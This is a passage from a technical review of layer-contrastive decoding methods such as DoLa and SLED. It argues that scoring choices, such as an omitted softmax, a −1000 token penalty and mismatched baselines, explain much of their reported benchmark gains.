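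The middle layers seem to contain usable information, even if the vocabulary head decodes it poorly. The same paper tested whether FLAN-T5-Large could follow an instruction to end a proverb in an unusual way. Adding a suitable vector to the hidden state at layer 10 raised its success rate from 52.0% to 99.7%. The vector came from 100 examples of the same task, so the result is weak evidence about other instructions. It does show that changing a layer's hidden state can help even when subtracting that layer's predictions does not.

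### Few results for the newest models

There is little evidence on current open-weight families. A non-exhaustive search found no tests of layer-contrastive decoding on Llama 4, DeepSeek's full-size models or dedicated reasoning models. Rashtchian and Juan report that SLED improved accuracy on Gemma 3 and on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight family, but their text gives no figures for individual models.

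The available results for Alibaba's Qwen models are discouraging, but they don't test DoLa's selection rule. *The Alignment Paradox* contrasted fixed layers in a 36-layer Qwen model with 8 billion parameters. Subtracting layer 34 at half strength corrected 8 of 200 confident errors but made 89 of 200 correct answers wrong. In LLaMA-7B, a layer two steps from the end was the best fixed choice on TruthfulQA. The tests are different, but the comparison suggests that a layer that works well in one family may work badly in another.

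*MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* includes DoLa in its tests on two Qwen models that describe images. With DoLa, 55.6% of Qwen3-VL's captions mentioned an object that was not in the picture, compared with 36.5% for the older Qwen2.5-VL. The two models may produce captions of different length and detail whatever the decoding method, so the higher rate doesn't mean that DoLa made the newer model worse.

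Software errors can also look like a weakness of the model. A program should normalise Qwen3's last hidden state once before applying the vocabulary head. Ruscio and Thompson found that normalising it twice, as an earlier version of their code did, was especially damaging in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The top token then matched the model's real one at most 34% of the time, compared with at least 98% after the correction. Anyone who tries DoLa on a new family should first check that the code reproduces the model's ordinary prediction at the last layer.

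The lack of tests on reasoning models matters because these models often write thousands of tokens before they answer, so a contrast that disturbs only a few tokens in a short answer has many more chances to cause an error. DoLa lowered GSM8K accuracy in four of the five newer models that Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested, so its gains on the original LLaMA models are weak evidence that it would help reasoning models.

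## Which design choices produce the gains

Papers on layer contrast usually differ in more than their choice of premature layer. They also differ in how they score fixed answers, where they get their plain-decoding scores, which candidate layers they give DoLa and whether they penalise repetition. Several of these differences affect the results more than the choice of premature layer does.

### The missing softmax

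When DoLa generates text, a softmax turns its log ratios back into probabilities. Chuang and colleagues leave this step out on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, and only there, because they found that it raised the scores. The results for LLaMA-7B were as follows:

| Scoring | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain decoding | 25.6 | 40.6 | 19.2 |
| DoLa with softmax | 31.9 | 52.2 | 28.2 |
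| DoLa without softmax | 32.2 | 63.8 | 32.1 |

The omission accounts for half of DoLa's 23.2-point gain on MC2, 30% of its gain on MC3 and almost none of its gain on MC1.

An answer's score is the sum of its token scores, and MC2 is the true answers' share of the exponentiated scores summed over all answers. With the softmax, each token's score is a log probability, so an extra token cannot raise the answer's score. Without the softmax, each token's score is the raw log ratio, which is positive whenever the token is more probable at the final layer than at the premature one, so extra tokens can raise the answer's score.

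Suppose a question has a true answer of three tokens and a false answer of two. Suppose also that every token is three times as probable at the final layer as at the premature layer, and that the softmax would give each token a probability of 0.5.

| Answer | With softmax | Without softmax |
|---|---|---|
| True, three tokens | 0.5³ = 0.125 | 3³ = 27 |
| False, two tokens | 0.5² = 0.25 | 3² = 9 |
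| MC2 | 33% | 75% |

The contrast treats all tokens alike here, so it carries no information about which answer is true. MC2 more than doubles only because the true answer is longer. If the false answer were longer, the contrast would lower MC2 from 67% to 25%.

This effect can occur even when the early layer's output is uninformative. If the premature layer spreads its probability evenly over 32,000 tokens, each log ratio equals the ordinary log-probability plus ln 32,000, or about 10.4. The softmax cancels that constant, but without the softmax, every answer gets a bonus of about 10.4 per token. This may be why contrasting with layer 0 alone produced about 90% of DoLa's gain on MC2, and why four different selection rules scored almost the same on Llama-3.1-8B. Ranking the reference answers by length alone would show how much length can contribute to the score, but none of the papers discussed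 here reports that test.

For LLaMA-33B, Sakai and colleagues found that the scores of a question's true answers had a standard deviation of 31.3 under DoLa. They interpret this wide spread as a sign that DoLa concentrates confidence on one correct answer. A length bonus is a simpler possible explanation, since three extra tokens would raise a score by about 31.

The best true answer scored an average of 14.8 higher than the best false one, a ratio of about 2.7 million after exponentiation. With gaps that large, MC2 is close to 1 on a question if any true answer ranks first and close to 0 otherwise. MC1 requires one designated answer to rank first. The two metrics can therefore move in opposite directions. For LLaMA-33B in the original paper, MC2 rose by 12.8 points while MC1 fell by 1.2.

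### The −1000 penalty

The plausibility constraint also affects the scores of fixed answers. Even with −1000 in place of −∞, a single excluded token reduces the whole answer's probability to zero, because e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ rounds to zero in ordinary computer arithmetic. If only one answer has no excluded token, MC2 is 100% when that answer is true and zero when it is false, whatever the early layers predict. If every answer contains an excluded token, the result depends on how the program handles zero divided by zero.

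MC1 and MC3 compare the totals before exponentiation, so the penalty ranks the answers by how many excluded tokens they contain. The contrast mostly breaks ties between answers with the same number.

Chuang and colleagues use the same penalty on FACTOR, where one excluded token lowers the average score of a 20-token sentence by about 50. SLED's similar cut-off seems to produce most of its gain on FACTOR, and DoLa's may do the same. This would help explain why DoLa, the best fixed layers and all three attention rules score between 62.0% and 62.7% on the Wikipedia set with LLaMA-7B. But the cut-off does not guarantee a gain, because random layer selection kept it and still scored below plain decoding in the three larger models.

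Papers differ on whether the constraint applies to TruthfulQA. *Improving Factuality in Large Language Models via Decoding-Time Hallucinatory and Truthful Comparators* (2024) scores the test from probabilities without the constraint. Sakai and colleagues include it in their description of DoLa, but the spread of their scores suggests that it had little influence. If two true answers to a question differed by one excluded token, the standard deviation for that question would be about 500. The average standard deviation was 31.3, so such a difference could occur in fewer than a tenth of the questions.

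Chuang and colleagues do not report a control run with the constraint but no contrast. This could easily be done by using a uniform distribution in place of the premature layer's output. With the softmax, any change from plain decoding would come from the constraint, whereas without it the run would measure the combined effect of the constraint and the length bonus.

The plausibility constraint, which removes unlikely tokens, changes nothing by itself under greedy decoding, because the most probable token always passes. Chuang and colleagues decoded greedily on open-ended TruthfulQA, StrategyQA and GSM8K, so the constraint alone cannot explain the gains on those benchmarks. On the 80 chatbot questions, they sampled tokens at a temperature of 0.7, so the constraint may account for part of the higher ratings that GPT-4 gave DoLa's answers.

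### The same model with different baselines

The next table compares published scores for plain decoding, with no contrast of any kind. Each cell gives MC1, MC2 and MC3.

| Model | SLED paper | END paper |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 35.6 / 57.5 / 32.1 | 33.5 / 50.6 / 24.4 |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | 36.5 / 63.1 / 32.8 | 35.3 / 53.3 / 26.6 |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 36.0 / 64.2 / 33.0 | 37.3 / 56.3 / 27.9 |

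The SLED paper's MC2 scores are 7 to 10 points higher, probably because Zhang and colleagues left out the softmax for plain decoding as well as for the contrastive methods. The scores differ far more on MC2 and MC3 than on MC1, as in the DoLa ablation. This explanation is an inference, because the prompts may also differ.

In the END paper, Wu and colleagues took the multiple-choice scores in their main comparison from the activation decoding paper by Chen and colleagues, so they are not an independent measurement of the 7B baseline. In those scores, DoLa barely differs from plain decoding, with an MC2 of 50.5 against 50.6.

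In the SLED paper too, most of DoLa's advantage disappears when both methods are scored the same way. DoLa's largest MC2 gain over plain decoding across the six LLaMA-2 models is 4.5 points, with LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, where it scores 61.9. Its largest MC2 loss is 9.8 points, and it lowers MC1 and MC3 in all six models. In the original DoLa paper, it raised MC3 by 10 to 14 points.

The SLED paper gave DoLa a larger set of candidate layers, but in DoLa's original experiments, using all the even layers instead of the top bucket lowered MC3 by only 0.9 to 3.8 points. Unless LLaMA-2 is much more sensitive to the candidate set than LLaMA, most of the gap between the papers has another cause, and the most obvious possibility is the way plain decoding was scored.

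Results agree better when papers share a scoring method. The *LayerCake* paper (Wu, Zhu and colleagues) follows the SLED paper's evaluation protocol, and its MC2 scores for DoLa and SLED on the 7B and 13B base models are within 1.4 points of the original scores. On StrategyQA, its scores for both methods match the SLED paper's to the second decimal, so they were probably copied and are not an independent check.

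Sakai and colleagues used the same models and top buckets as the original DoLa paper. Their plain-decoding scores are close to the original ones, but their DoLa scores are not. Each cell gives MC1 and MC2.

| Model | Chuang and colleagues | Sakai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 32.2 / 63.8 | 34.6 / 56.5 |
| LLaMA-13B | 28.9 / 64.9 | 30.5 / 59.0 |
| LLaMA-33B | 30.5 / 62.3 | 32.0 / 57.7 |
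| LLaMA-65B | 31.1 / 64.6 | 33.3 / 58.7 |

At every size, MC1 is about two points higher in the newer runs and MC2 is five to seven points lower. This pattern is too regular to be chance, so the programs probably score the answers differently. The softmax alone does not explain the difference, because 56.5 lies between the original scores with and without the softmax. The −1000 penalty may also contribute, since it seems to have had little effect in the newer runs.

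The choice of baseline can inflate a gain in the same way. On GSM8K with LLaMA-33B, DoLa scored 35.5%, while two-model contrastive decoding with LLaMA-7B as the amateur scored 28.4%. Chuang and colleagues then tried smaller amateurs, and the best one raised contrastive decoding to 34.9%, reducing the gap from 7.1 points to 0.6.

### Repetition penalties and candidate layers

On GSM8K, DoLa lowered LLaMA-2-70B's score by 13 points in Zhang and colleagues' runs, but raised LLaMA-65B's by 2.8 points in the original runs by Chuang and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues used all the early layers and no repetition penalty, while Chuang and colleagues used layers 0 to 19 and a penalty of 1.2.

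The comparison shows that DoLa can seriously harm results away from its recommended settings. It cannot show whether the choice of layers or the penalty caused the harm, because both changed, along with the model. It also cannot show that SLED beats a well-configured DoLa. Four runs on one model, using all layers or the bottom bucket, each with and without the penalty, would separate the effects of the two settings.

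Repetition can lower accuracy even without factual or arithmetic errors, because an answer that never reaches its conclusion counts as wrong. In an example from the SLED paper, LLaMA-2-13B with DoLa starts to state the height of Achilles and then writes zeros endlessly.

The same penalty also affects the methods differently. It divides a positive score by 1.2 if the token has already appeared. A logit of 18 falls to 15, which cuts the token's odds by a factor of 20. A DoLa log ratio of 2 falls to 1.67, which cuts them by a factor of only 1.4. If the program applies the penalty after the contrast, the effect will therefore usually be milder for DoLa than for plain decoding or SLED, whose scores stay on the scale of ordinary logits.

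Zhang and colleagues' tests of LLaMA-2-13B on StrategyQA fit this account:

| Repetition penalty | 1 (none) | 1.02 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoLa | 65.6 | 66.0 | 66.4 | 67.2 | 66.6 |
| SLED | 66.8 | 69.4 | 65.7 | 60.9 | 54.8 |

DoLa tolerates a repetition penalty of 2, while SLED loses 12 points. Chuang and colleagues found that the penalty improved DoLa on StrategyQA and GSM8K but hurt plain decoding, so a fair comparison would tune it separately for each method. Plain decoding scored 66.1% without a penalty, but the SLED paper does not report its score with a mild one. SLED's best lead, 3.3 points, therefore comes from comparing tuned SLED with untuned plain decoding.

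### Tests by outsiders

Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe, who proposed neither DoLa nor SLED, tested both in *Decoding Uncertainty* (2025). They mainly studied how decoding affects a model's ability to signal its own errors, but they also measured output quality. The table gives their results for two models. ROUGE-L measures overlap with a reference answer, BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation, and HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems.

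| Test | LLaMA-2-7B-Chat: greedy / DoLa / SLED | Llama-3-8B-SFT: greedy / DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, ROUGE-L | 11.4 / 11.6 / 10.9 | 53.0 / 55.7 |
| German to English, BLEU | 17.4 / 17.3 / 14.2 | 40.2 / 41.3 |
| HumanEval, % solved | 34.8 / 36.6 / 47.0 | 48.2 / 49.4 |

DoLa's results are close to those of greedy decoding in most cases. In two comparisons on HumanEval, it solved three and two more problems than greedy decoding, but it solved ten fewer with another version of Llama-3-8B that was trained further on human preferences. SLED solved 20 more HumanEval problems than greedy decoding but produced worse translations. The SLED search covered six combinations of settings, and HumanEval has no separate validation set, so SLED's programming gain may come partly from choosing settings on the test problems.

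The best bucket for DoLa also depended on the metric. For LLaMA-2-7B-Chat's summaries, the lower half of the layers gave the best ROUGE-L score, while the upper half gave the best AlignScore, which measures factual consistency.

To test the uncertainty estimates, Hashimoto and colleagues discarded the answers with the lowest probabilities first and measured how much the average quality of the rest improved. A score of 100 would mean that the answers were ranked perfectly by quality. On TriviaQA, DoLa scored slightly below greedy decoding for all three models in their main comparison, with 61.2 against 63.0 for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. DoLa also roughly halved the average entropy of the predictions, which makes the model look more certain. The plausibility constraint would cause some of that drop by itself, because it removes unlikely tokens.

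We can learn little about SLED from its uncertainty score of −12.7 on TriviaQA. The study lists average negative log-likelihoods for SLED between −1,721 and −4,219, but the negative logarithm of a probability is never below zero. The program evidently used unnormalised scores, much like those behind the multiple-choice results.

*Lost in Contrast* (2026) compared two versions of DoLa that differ only in how they compute the divergence used to select the early layer. Nine models that process images and text answered the same 101 image questions with each version. One version gave 307 correct answers out of 909 and the other gave 306. In 39 cases, one version was correct and the other was wrong, with each version ahead about equally often. The largest gap in a single model was 36 correct answers against 30, which could easily be chance with so few questions.

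In the fixed-layer tests in *The Alignment Paradox*, subtracting layer 31 of Mistral-7B at a strength of 0.2 corrected none of the 200 confident errors and lost two of the 200 correct answers. At a strength of 0.5 with normalisation, it corrected three errors and lost six correct answers.

### The missing controls, run on images

Research on vision-language models includes several controls that the DoLa literature lacks. The methods in this research contrast the model's normal prediction with its prediction from a degraded input. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) adds noise to the image, instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) adds a misleading instruction, and self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the least informative parts of the image.

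*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) tested the plausibility constraint without contrast on yes-or-no questions about images. Across six combinations of model and question type, the constraint alone raised accuracy over ordinary sampling by 1.3 to 1.9 points, while the best contrastive method for each combination raised it by 1.4 to 2.6 points.

*Self-Introspective Decoding* (2024) did the reverse, removing the constraint from each method. With sampling, 51.3% of captions mentioned an object not in the picture. VCD and ICD lowered this to 48.0% and 48.7% with the constraint, but without it their rates rose to 51.9% and 52.2%, slightly worse than sampling. SID, the paper's own method, kept most of its gain without the constraint, as its rate rose only from 45.0% to 46.5%.

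Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, tested whether the contrast targets the error. They asked LLaVA-1.5-7B 9,000 questions about whether an object was in a picture and examined its "yes" answers. In the VCD runs, 257 of these were wrong and 3,453 were right. A useful correction would push the wrong answers towards "no" without shifting the right ones.

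VCD did not selectively counter wrong answers. In a random pair of one wrong and one right answer, its shift was less favourable to the wrong one 52% of the time, about the rate expected by chance, and it pushed 96.5% of the wrong answers further towards yes. SID's shift was less favourable to the wrong answer in 69% of pairs, but only because it pushed the wrong answers towards yes less strongly, on average, than the right ones. To check that the measurement could detect a real effect, Bendre and colleagues added an artificial shift that was selective by design, which scored 88%.

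The reason seems to be that the weaker prediction contains much of the same information. Even with the spoiled input, a simple classifier could tell from the hidden states whether the object was present, so subtracting the weaker prediction cancels much of that signal. Adding the same constant to the difference between the yes and no scores on every question raised accuracy from 85.5% to 86.9%, more than any of the three contrastive methods achieved. The constant was the best of those tried on these same questions, so the gain would probably be smaller on new ones.

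Bendre and colleagues also had three models write captions. The table gives the percentage that mentioned an absent object, so lower is better.

| Model | Sampling | VCD | SID | Constraint only | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 57.4 | 57.2 | 51.8 | 53.4 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31.2 | 28.8 | 29.6 | 23.5 | 22.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 33.5 | 33.5 | 33.2 | 29.7 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding did best in all three models, and the constraint alone beat both contrastive methods in two of them. When Bendre and colleagues replaced VCD's shift in LLaVA with random noise of similar size, the rate fell from 57.2% to 51.4%. That is two points better than the constraint alone, even though the noise contained no information about the picture. With only 500 images, differences of two points in this table therefore mean little.

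These findings may not carry over to DoLa. The weaker prediction in these methods comes from a complete network, whereas an early layer may not contain the fact yet. In LLaVA, the classifier could not reliably detect the object until layer 8, so a contrast with an earlier layer would not cancel the signal in the same way. Yes-or-no questions also have only two answers, and a uniform push towards one of them can change the score without using the image. Much of the apparent gain in captions comes from comparing with random sampling, while DoLa's main generation tests already compare with greedy decoding.

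The same method of measurement can be applied to DoLa by computing its log ratios on questions that the model gets wrong and checking whether the ratios favour the right token more often than chance. None of the layer-contrast papers discussed here reports this test.

### Ranking the choices

The table ranks the design choices by how little else changed between runs and how many models the test covered, not by effect size.

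| Choice | Best comparison | Effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitting the softmax | DoLa with and without it | +11.6 on MC2, +0.3 on MC1 | One model; affects only the scoring of fixed answers |
| Keeping the top layers in the weaker prediction | Zhu and colleagues' ablation | About +5 points on multilingual arithmetic | One model and one test |
| Excluding unlikely tokens | SLED with its correction almost switched off | 13.5 of a 16-point gain on FACTOR | Small sample; no effect alone under greedy decoding |
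| Restricting the candidate layers | DoLa's top bucket against all even layers | +0.9 to +3.8 on MC3 | Needs validation data |
| Choosing when to contrast | ActLCD against DoLa in five models | +2.1 to +7.9 on GSM8K | ActLCD also learns from labelled mistakes |
| Penalising repetition | DoLa at several penalties | Up to +1.6 on StrategyQA | One model, with no matching test of plain decoding |
| Choosing the layer by divergence | DoLa against a fixed layer | Mixed | The best fixed layer varies between samples |

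The Jensen–Shannon rule is last in the table because its results are mixed. It usually does worse than a fixed layer on FACTOR and usually does better on GSM8K. The evidence for changing when to contrast covers more models than most of the rows above it, but it doesn't separate the benefit of timing from the benefit of the extra data. To separate them, Zhang, Chen and colleagues would have to train a policy on uninformative labels.
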